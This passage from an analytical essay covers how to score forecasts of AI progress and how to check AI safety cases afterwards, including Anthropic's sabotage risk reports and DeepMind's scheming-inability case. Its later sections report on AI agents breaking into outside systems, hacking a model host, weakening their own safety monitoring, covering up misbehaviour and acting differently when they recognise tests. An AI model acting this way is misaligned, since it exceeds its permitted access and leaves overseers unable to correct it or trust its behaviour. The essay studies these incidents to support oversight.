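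Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if its first word was offensive. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, the forecast for the worst of 2,050 prompts, based on a sample of 250, was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). They chose this case to illustrate a large error, but it extrapolated to only about eight times as many prompts, whereas a developer might have to extrapolate from a million to several billion.

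They attribute the error to several causes. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the plot is really a curve, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test sample lacks a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that users will send, the forecast will tend to be too low, much as a risk assessment underestimates risk when the analyst omits a type of accident.

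A forecasting formula cannot recover information that the sample does not contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its behaviour easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, use the test part to forecast the worst scores in the deployment part, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. The training acts only on scores that it would lower, to keep the model from becoming more predictable by becoming worse.

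In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this training method cut the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60, while training the model only to be safer cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training reduced the worst-case risk by about the same amount. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method cut the squared error by a median factor of 3.3. However, the training prompts have to include the rare, dangerous kinds, so a developer who has not thought of a danger would probably still get a forecast that is too low.

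## Scoring expert forecasts of AI capabilities and harms

Risk assessments rely on experts and superforecasters for questions such as when a future model will be able to help a novice make a virus, and how likely an epidemic would then be. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting contests. Replaying old conversations helps forecast how a finished model will behave, but it can't answer these questions.

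Experts' forecasts of capabilities and of harms need separate scores, because the same person can be too optimistic about one and too pessimistic about the other. An expert who expects a dangerous capability in 2035 is too optimistic about the danger if it arrives in 2026. The same expert may be too pessimistic if they also forecast an epidemic that never happens.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have since resolved. Several concerned AI, and the table shows the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts assigned to the actual outcomes of four of them.

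| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average Brier score | 0.82 | 0.58 |

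The Brier score in the last row is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters score (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Both groups scored much worse than 0.25 on these four events because they expected slower progress.

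That selection of questions is harsh on the forecasters, because many of the tournament's other questions were about unlikely events that did not occur, and a forecaster who gives such an event 2.3 percent scores 0.0005. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat either of two baseline forecasts, "no change" and a simple continuation of the trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it also did not beat the trend forecast.

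The participants underestimated AI but overestimated green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually captured. Both the underestimates and the overestimates made the future look safer than it turned out to be.

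### From a test score to an epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Institute, linked AI capabilities to the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. It collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent on the assumption that AI models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

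The participants also forecast when a model would match the virologists, and most expected it years later than it happened. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* reports that models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions within the experts' own specialities, with OpenAI's o3 scoring best. Beating individual experts is easier than matching a top team, so strict scoring would also need the team's result. Even so, the forecasts clearly put this capability too late, and so were too optimistic about danger.

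Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical help from AI models. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. One randomly chosen group could use only the internet, while the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

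| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages imply five successes without AI and four with it. AI could still have helped a little, since a 95 percent confidence interval for four successes among 77 people runs from about 1 to 13 percent. That interval excludes the median forecast of 27 percent. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, but there were only 17 virologists, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

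In mid-2025, models could answer virology questions better than most virologists but gave novices no detectable help with laboratory work. This is a reason to doubt that passing the test should by itself multiply the risk of an epidemic by five. Active Site's trial provides little evidence about later models, and its tasks covered only part of what an attacker would have to do.

Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, the median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Like an accident-free record at a single plant, a 2028 without such an outbreak would be weak evidence for choosing between the estimates of 0.3 and 1.5 percent, since it would favour the lower one by a factor of only about 1.01.

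### How fast AI 2027 came true

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate its own development and lead to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Such a story isn't expected to come true in every detail, so its authors score the pace of actual AI progress against the scenario's. A pace of 1 means AI is progressing as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

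*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that progress in 2025 was about 0.65 times as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best score reached 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion months later than predicted.

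The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The group preferred to average within each category first, which lowers the result to between 0.58 and 0.66 and makes its own scenario look worse. This method is sensible because the seven forecasts about computing power are not independent tests.

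By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing at 0.7 to 0.9 times the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* was therefore somewhat too pessimistic about how soon danger would come. Its political forecasts were less accurate than its technical ones. In the scenario, China was merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but there was no sign of that.

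The group had meanwhile used its February result to correct the forecast, much as an engineer multiplies the next predicted settlement by a measured bias. At 0.65 times the forecast pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the group also allowed for an expected slowdown in computing power and hiring, the period shifted to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

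In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts actual events five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. They now think AI will probably be able to replace a leading company's human researchers during 2027.

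The factor of 1.7 is an estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3, which would reduce AI's contribution to about 1.2. Still, a correction based on 2025 assumed a constant process, and AI's growing share of AI research may have changed it.

### Panels and surveys

Other forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI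 progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, adds other LEAP results and a survey of AI researchers.

| Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 421 survey respondents | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Same | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Same | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
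| Same | Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Same | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LEAP experts | Longest software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| LEAP superforecasters | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
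| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Year AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | 2026 |

Here, the length of a software task is the time a human expert would need to complete it. When LEAP asked that question on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. A new measurement more than doubled the record before the survey closed, bringing it close to the panel's forecast for the whole year in under three weeks.

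Todd, a LEAP member, made the same mistake. In 2025 he forecast a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. Models reached 40 percent a year early and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd argues publicly that AI is advancing fast, which may have influenced which comparisons he chose, but the scores are easy to check.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society did not err in the same direction. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The 421 respondents expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. These are not measures of catastrophe, but they show that forecasters can underestimate the technology and still overestimate how soon the public will react to it.

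### Twenty misses or one

Forecasts that were too slow on several benchmarks are not independent evidence that experts are biased, because a better model tends to score higher on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI notes that results on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate with those on the coding and security tests, perhaps because they all depend on one underlying level of ability.

Suppose two forecasters answer the same twenty benchmark questions. Ana gives each event a 20 percent chance, Ben gives each 60 percent, and all twenty events happen.

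| | Ana (20%) | Ben (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Chance of this result if the questions are independent | 1 in 95 trillion | 1 in 27,000 |
| Chance of this result if one cause decides all twenty | 1 in 5 | 3 in 5 |

If the questions are independent, the result favours Ben by a factor of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If all twenty depend on whether AI progress is fast or slow that year, it favours him by a factor of three, as a single question would. In that case, Ana could be perfectly calibrated and still get this score one year in five. The Brier scores are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one applies.

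Real questions fall somewhere between independent and perfectly correlated. If the outcomes of n questions have an average correlation of r, the average score is about as reliable as one from n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. For twenty questions with an average correlation of 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about two independent questions.

The same arithmetic applies to the 2022 tournament. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four outcomes gives about 1 in 32,000, but this assumes the outcomes were independent. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would be 2.3 percent, the probability of the least likely one. For the experts, the figures are 1 in 500 and 8.6 percent. The superforecasters still did worse, but the evidence against them is much weaker than four independent failures would be.

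Scorers can limit the problem by grouping related questions and counting each group once, as the AI Futures Project did with questions about computing power. They can also wait for results from more years, because misses in 2022, 2024 and 2025 by different people on different questions count for more than twenty misses from one survey. Even then, forecasters who read each other's work may share an error for years.

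### When wording decides the score

AI Digest's survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in four areas during 2025. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy, 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 40 percent for persuasion. OpenAI raised the first three, which gives the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50 percent every time. The organisers voided the persuasion question because OpenAI removed that category. If it had counted, the average would have been 0.233 with a "no" or 0.283 with a "yes". The questions depend on OpenAI's decisions about its own labels, so even a perfect score would not show that anyone had forecast actual harm.

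*AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 deployed chatbots would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote to the prediction excluded behaviour that users had encouraged, but users had only partly prompted Grok's behaviour, so the AI Futures Project did not settle whether the prediction was correct.

Some questions resolve by opinion. LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all desk work better than most professionals, resolves when more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists. Forecasters therefore have to predict their colleagues' judgment as well as the technology. Readers can also mistake a forecast that 30 percent of a panel will describe progress as rapid for a 30 percent chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its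 report after critics found an error of this kind, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### From next year to 2050

The forecasts that matter most for safety often cover decades, but the people who make them may be judged on questions about the next year. A study described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That skill is impressive, but it doesn't show how accurately superforecasters can predict events decades away.

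In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk by 2100. Similarly, Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. One explanation is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean. For example, a forecaster who thinks benchmarks leave out the hardest parts of real work can predict the scores accurately and still expect AGI in 2060.

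Long-range forecasts have also shifted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in results published in 2018, to 2047 in a 2023 survey. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. At least one of these groups must have been wrong about the date, but the shifts alone don't show which.

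Forecasts of human extinction are also hard to score because nobody would be left to score one that came true, so any record people can inspect will make such forecasts look too high. Forecasts of intermediate steps are easier to test. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected that if Active Site repeated its trial with 2026 models, 7 percent of the novices with AI would complete the tasks, rising to 11 percent in 2030. A much higher result would show that the forecasters had overcorrected after the first trial, without anyone having to wait for data on deaths.

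## What reviewing an AI safety case afterwards requires

OpenAI could score its forecasts for GPT-5.4 because it had named 20 behaviours, predicted a rate for each and then counted how often each occurred. Companies rarely give so many numbers when they argue that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published long arguments about the danger that a model will work against its developer. A later reviewer of these documents first has to work out which of their claims an observation could contradict.

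### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the "sabotage risk" from its model Claude Opus 4, meaning the risk that the model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report does not cover people who deliberately misuse the model. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and relied heavily on three claims:

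1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially when it has to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next, although it may do clearly misaligned things in rare, isolated contexts.

Anthropic applied these claims to nine pathways to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company, and slanting the information that reaches government decision-makers. It graded the protection against each as strong, moderate or weak. It considered protection weakest against leaks of sensitive information, which it thought the most likely pathway to cause a significant incident but also the furthest from a catastrophe.

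The second claim rests partly on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one without being caught. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the hidden task. Anthropic admitted that better prompts might have improved the model's performance.

Near the end of the report, Anthropic lists thirteen claims that its conclusion depends on, each with a circumstance that would cast doubt on it. Some of these circumstances are precise enough to check. For example, the claim about monitoring comes into doubt if the company deploys a new model where one of the pathways clearly applies and fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does. The claim about testing for deception comes into doubt if a new method more than halves the failure rate of Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests.

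Most of the thirteen circumstances concern new models or new tests, and few concern what a model does in use. One of those few is an "unexpected and egregiously misaligned action" by a model that has passed an alignment audit, if the action could substantially raise the risk from one of the pathways. Two people could disagree about whether the same incident was egregious. The report also gives no probability for the overall risk, because Anthropic did not think anyone understood the pathways well enough to agree on one.

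Anthropic reached the same conclusion, "very low but not negligible", for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR (2026) agreed, but added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It is reasonable to use experience after release as evidence about risk, but a few weeks without a reported incident is weak evidence if incidents take months to surface.

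Anthropic now also writes broader reports, the first of which, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, a blogger who follows the company closely, Anthropic's policy promises a new report every three to six months and says each should review past decisions. Anthropic commits only to "work towards" outside review of every report, and it can change the policy at any time.

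The second broad report, in August, revised two earlier ratings. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after finding that one of its classifiers (software that screens conversations for dangerous content) had had a gap for eleven months. The earlier rating had relied on a safeguard that was not fully working, a mistake that engineers also make. The size of either revision can't be measured, because "very low" and "low" have no numbers attached.

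### DeepMind's argument that its model cannot scheme

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
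- Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

If the first part is true, a reviewer only needs to confirm that one ability is absent. Otherwise, the tests do not establish safety, however well the researchers ran them.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used two accidents to challenge the first part. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both required only access to a powerful system whose ordinary controls failed, not stealth. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers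 chose for severe harm. Both were also accidents, but a misaligned model with the same access could presumably do similar damage on purpose.

The safety case does not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold. A later reviewer would also need to know whether "the model" includes the tools and memory connected to it, and whether "internal deployment" means all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, or only some teams, and which ones. The safety case does not specify any of this. Engineers in other industries normally set targets for how far to reduce each risk and derive safety requirements from them. DeepMind published no such targets, so the reviewers could not tell whether it had any.

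Barrett and colleagues also asked how long the case stays valid. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so the developer is working to add abilities that the case depends on the model lacking. They therefore want the safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Otherwise, nobody has to withdraw the case when the model or its use changes.

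On the second part of the argument, the reviewers found that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks these abilities in real use. The reviewers judged the document as if it had justified a decision to deploy the model, but they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it that way. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument and some of its weaknesses unusually clearly, which made such a detailed critique possible.

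### A claim about speed, checked within three months

The closest thing to an outside check on one of these forecasts concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold Anthropic has set itself as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then the company plans to have stronger security and to monitor all of its internal AI development. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

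METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also compared the public August report with a private version and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

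These findings do not show that Anthropic's statement about the threshold was false. The confidence interval includes values below two. METR's figure also describes October, and Anthropic finished training two of its unreleased models after the period covered by the August report. The 1.9 measures the whole acceleration, while Anthropic's statement was about the part that AI causes, which Lifland and colleagues estimate at about 1.7. The statement may therefore have been correct even though the public report as a whole gave too low an impression. METR's judgment that it did so deserves weight because METR saw the private version, but other people cannot check that judgment.

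In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already objected that Anthropic's argument about automated research in the February report overlooked the possibility that research might speed up substantially before AI could automate it fully. METR also warned that people tend to be poorly calibrated when surveyed about how much AI helps them. By autumn, Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, while measured progress had only about doubled. The two figures need not conflict, since a researcher may write code much faster and still wait as long for an experiment to finish, but a forecast of progress based on the survey alone would have been far off.

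In November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed from current ones. To judge whether the August statement was a miss, a forecaster would need to know whether that statement referred to expectations for future models or observations of current ones.

### The incidents of 2026

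Between July and October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had repeatedly acted outside their permitted limits in real systems. The table compares some of these incidents with the most relevant claims the companies had published earlier.

| Incident | Earlier claim | Did the claim cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models, including Claude Mythos 5, broke into outside systems during security tests | February 2026: the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions is "very low" | Not for Mythos 5, since the report covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models |
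| In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a police website | The same | The model was covered, but the harm was far below a catastrophe |
| OpenAI agents hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | April 2026: forecast rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.5 | No, since the forecasts were for chat replies |
| OpenAI agents weakened their own safety monitoring | The simulation for GPT-6 Astra looked for such behaviour in coding tasks | The behaviour was covered, but OpenAI has not published a matching rate from real use |

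None of these incidents refutes a published claim about catastrophe, partly because the claims were broad and their exceptions loose. In the Opus 4 report, Anthropic allowed for clearly misaligned actions in "rare isolated contexts". A single incident can always count as rare and isolated, so this claim needs a maximum rate before anyone can test it.

An assessment may also expire without anyone noticing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without permission. Its assessment period ended on 16 March. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases by mid-October, most of them dating from May or June. To decide whether the assessment should have anticipated these cases, a reviewer would need to know how long METR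 expected it to remain valid.

A company's first explanation of an incident may also be wrong. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this, according to a critic summarised in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. It still judges their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. The break-ins required both the setup mistake and this behaviour. Correcting the setup would have prevented them, but a model that ignores such evidence could cause trouble in another setting.

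A company's public summary is not enough to separate the causes. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks to investigate the four break-ins Anthropic had disclosed, according to Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion column. METR has also published a brief investigation of how the agents behaved and reasoned in the Hugging Face incident.

### What a reviewer needs, and what stands in the way

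A reviewer first needs dated claims with probabilities. Anthropic's staff could not agree on a probability of catastrophe, but the company could still publish each assessor's estimate and the range. It could also forecast smaller events that are likely enough to test. For example, it might give a 20 percent chance that it will confirm before 1 July that a model has tried at least once to weaken its own monitoring.

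Each claim also has to refer to a fixed version of the model. Anthropic allows the Opus 4 report to cover an update if it takes less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the original fine-tuning (the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour) and Anthropic expects no change in alignment. New models arrive much faster than reviews. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and by the time Anthropic finished the report in late October, it had released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover. Keeping a working copy of the old model would at least let someone rerun the tests later.

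Logs have to cover use inside the company, where Anthropic believes most of the sabotage risk lies, so public chats are unsuitable for checking many of these claims. Internal logs contain trade secrets and employees' private messages, and Bowman calls the trade-offs between monitoring, privacy and response time "still fairly rough". Outside customers are even harder to monitor because they can connect Claude to powerful tools without telling Anthropic.

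A lack of reported incidents is informative only if the company would probably have detected any that occurred. Suppose agents complete 30,000 tasks and the monitor flags none of them. If the monitor catches every incident, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of one incident in 10,000 tasks. If it catches only one incident in five, the bound rises to one in 2,000. A company can estimate the detection rate by having staff plant harmless fake incidents and counting how many the monitor catches, though real misbehaviour may be harder to spot. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which researchers spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring at Anthropic and then at OpenAI. The researchers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. METR also warns that AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

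Late detection causes a similar problem. The false police tip took about two months to surface. If that delay is typical, a company that finishes its January-to-June report on 30 June will miss many of the incidents from May and June. The reviewer should wait, or count only the first four months.

A count of incidents also needs a measure of exposure. OpenAI's 19 cases would imply a rate a thousand times higher if its agents had completed one million tasks than if they had completed one billion. Companies may regard these totals as commercially sensitive, but they could give them to a reviewer in confidence. The totals can still overstate the number of independent trials, because a thousand copies of one agent following the same faulty instruction are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

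Outside reviewers also need evidence that the public cannot see. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages for the study of research speed, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state which findings depended on the missing parts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster. That danger is real, and it is a reason to let several independent groups read the full version rather than only one. Blaze Media's column questions METR's independence because of personal ties between people at the two organisations. METR takes no payment for its evaluations,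 although AI companies give it access to models and free usage. A second reviewer without such ties would answer that objection better than further assurances from METR.

Finally, some safeguards prevent the events that would test a claim. If a company blocks every attempt to copy a model's weights, nobody learns whether the model could have used them. The company should decide in advance to count blocked attempts as outcomes, and to test the model in a sealed copy of the system with the safeguard switched off. If it can do neither, the reviewer should mark the claim "untested" rather than "confirmed". Gaps in safeguards, such as the eleven-month one in Anthropic's classifier, can provide unplanned evidence, because the logs from that time may show how people used the model without full screening.

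### If the model behaves differently under test

All these comparisons assume that tests are a fair sample of the model's behaviour. If an auditor runs 1,000 tests and sees no sabotage, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the rate of sabotage. But if the model recognises 900 of the tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one, only the other 100 are informative and the bound rises to 3 percent. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no upper bound on how often it would commit sabotage in real use.

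Records from real use then become the main evidence. Anthropic used them this way in the Opus 4 report, reasoning that a model that only pretended to be well behaved in testing should act differently once it was confident it had been deployed. Anthropic had seen no major shift of this kind in the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and took this as weak evidence that the similar Opus 4 was not pretending either. Behavior in testing and in real use is worth comparing again for every new model, because Anthropic noticed warning signs in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and expected later models to be able to subvert some of its tests deliberately. The comparison would not expose a model that also suspects monitoring in real use, or one that waits for a rare opportunity.

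Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. In the security tests that led to the break-ins, the models apparently took risks because they believed nothing around them was real. Such a model is dangerous when it mistakes a real situation for a test. A reviewer should therefore record what the model had been told about its surroundings and whether its reasoning showed that it believed this.

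### A specimen review

In this invented example, a company files three claims on 1 January about one version of a model that its own staff use as an agent. In September, a reviewer checks the claims against records from January to June.

| Entry | Bypassing the monitor | Stealing the weights | Lying about finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Happens in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks | The model cannot copy its weights out of the company | Happens equally often in tests and in real use |
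| Counts as a miss | A count with less than a 1 percent chance if the claim is true | One success, in use or in a drill | A difference with less than a 1 percent chance if the claim is true |
| Exposure | 400,000 tasks | No known attempts in use; 30 drills in a sealed copy of the network | 2,000 test replies and 10,000 real ones |
| Detection | Monitor found 16 of 20 planted cases | Drill staff watched every attempt | People checked every reply |
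| Result | 60 cases | No successes | 2 cases in tests, 30 in real use |
| Verdict | Refuted | Barely tested | Undecided |

If the first claim were true, the expected number of cases would be at most about 40. Even if the monitor caught every case, it would then catch 60 or more only about one time in 500. The monitor probably caught about 80 percent, so the true number is nearer 75, or 1.9 per 10,000 tasks. The reviewer should still check whether many of the 60 came from one faulty instruction, because the one-in-500 figure assumes the cases were independent.

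The second claim was not refuted, but 30 failed drills rule out only a success rate above about 10 percent. The drills also show nothing about the model's ability if it failed them deliberately.

For the third claim, the observed rate of lying was 0.1 percent in tests and 0.3 percent in real use. There were 32 cases in total, and a sixth of the replies came from tests. If the true rates were equal, two or fewer of the cases would fall in the tests about 8 percent of the time. The difference does not count as a miss under the rule the company chose, but it is a good reason to collect more test replies.

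### Risk reports and full safety cases

In the Opus 4 report, Anthropic aimed only to describe the existing level of risk, not to make a full safety case. This helps later checking, because a writer who does not have to prove a model safe has less reason to hide weak evidence. Thezvi was at first sceptical of the periodic reports, but *Anthropic Risk Report* credits them with revealing alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

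A full safety case might also have claimed more than the evidence could support. Bowman's team originally planned three separate arguments: that the model was not capable enough to commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that the company would catch it if it tried. If the arguments were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, all three would fail only one time in 1,000. But none was strong enough alone, because models could already do some frightening things without monitoring, the team could not rule out rare failures of alignment, and the monitoring was incomplete. The arguments also would not have been independent, since a model able to deceive its testers could undermine all three at once. The team instead defended a few dozen smaller claims, which gives a later reviewer more to check.

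A safety case is supposed to show that risk is below a stated limit, so it can fail. The weaker form, a report that only describes the risk as "low", sets no limit, and the company can raise the rating to "moderate" without having to do anything in response. Readers also depend more on Anthropic's good faith, since it chooses both the ratings and the response to them.

A document's label may matter less than its contents. Anthropic's risk report lists circumstances that would undermine its claims, while DeepMind's safety case, despite its more demanding name, does not specify when it lapses. For now, a risk report with specific claims and conditions seems preferable to a safety case that implies more certainty than anyone has. That preference should weaken as a model's possible harm grows, because a regulator deciding whether to permit it needs a limit to compare the risk with.

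Speed is another reason to prefer the simpler document. Bowman's team took about six months and gathered information from hundreds of people. Some of that work was useful immediately. For example, the team found that a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking affected two or three of the pathways. A longer process might have found more such problems, but by then staff would have been using a different model.

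### If there is no second forecast

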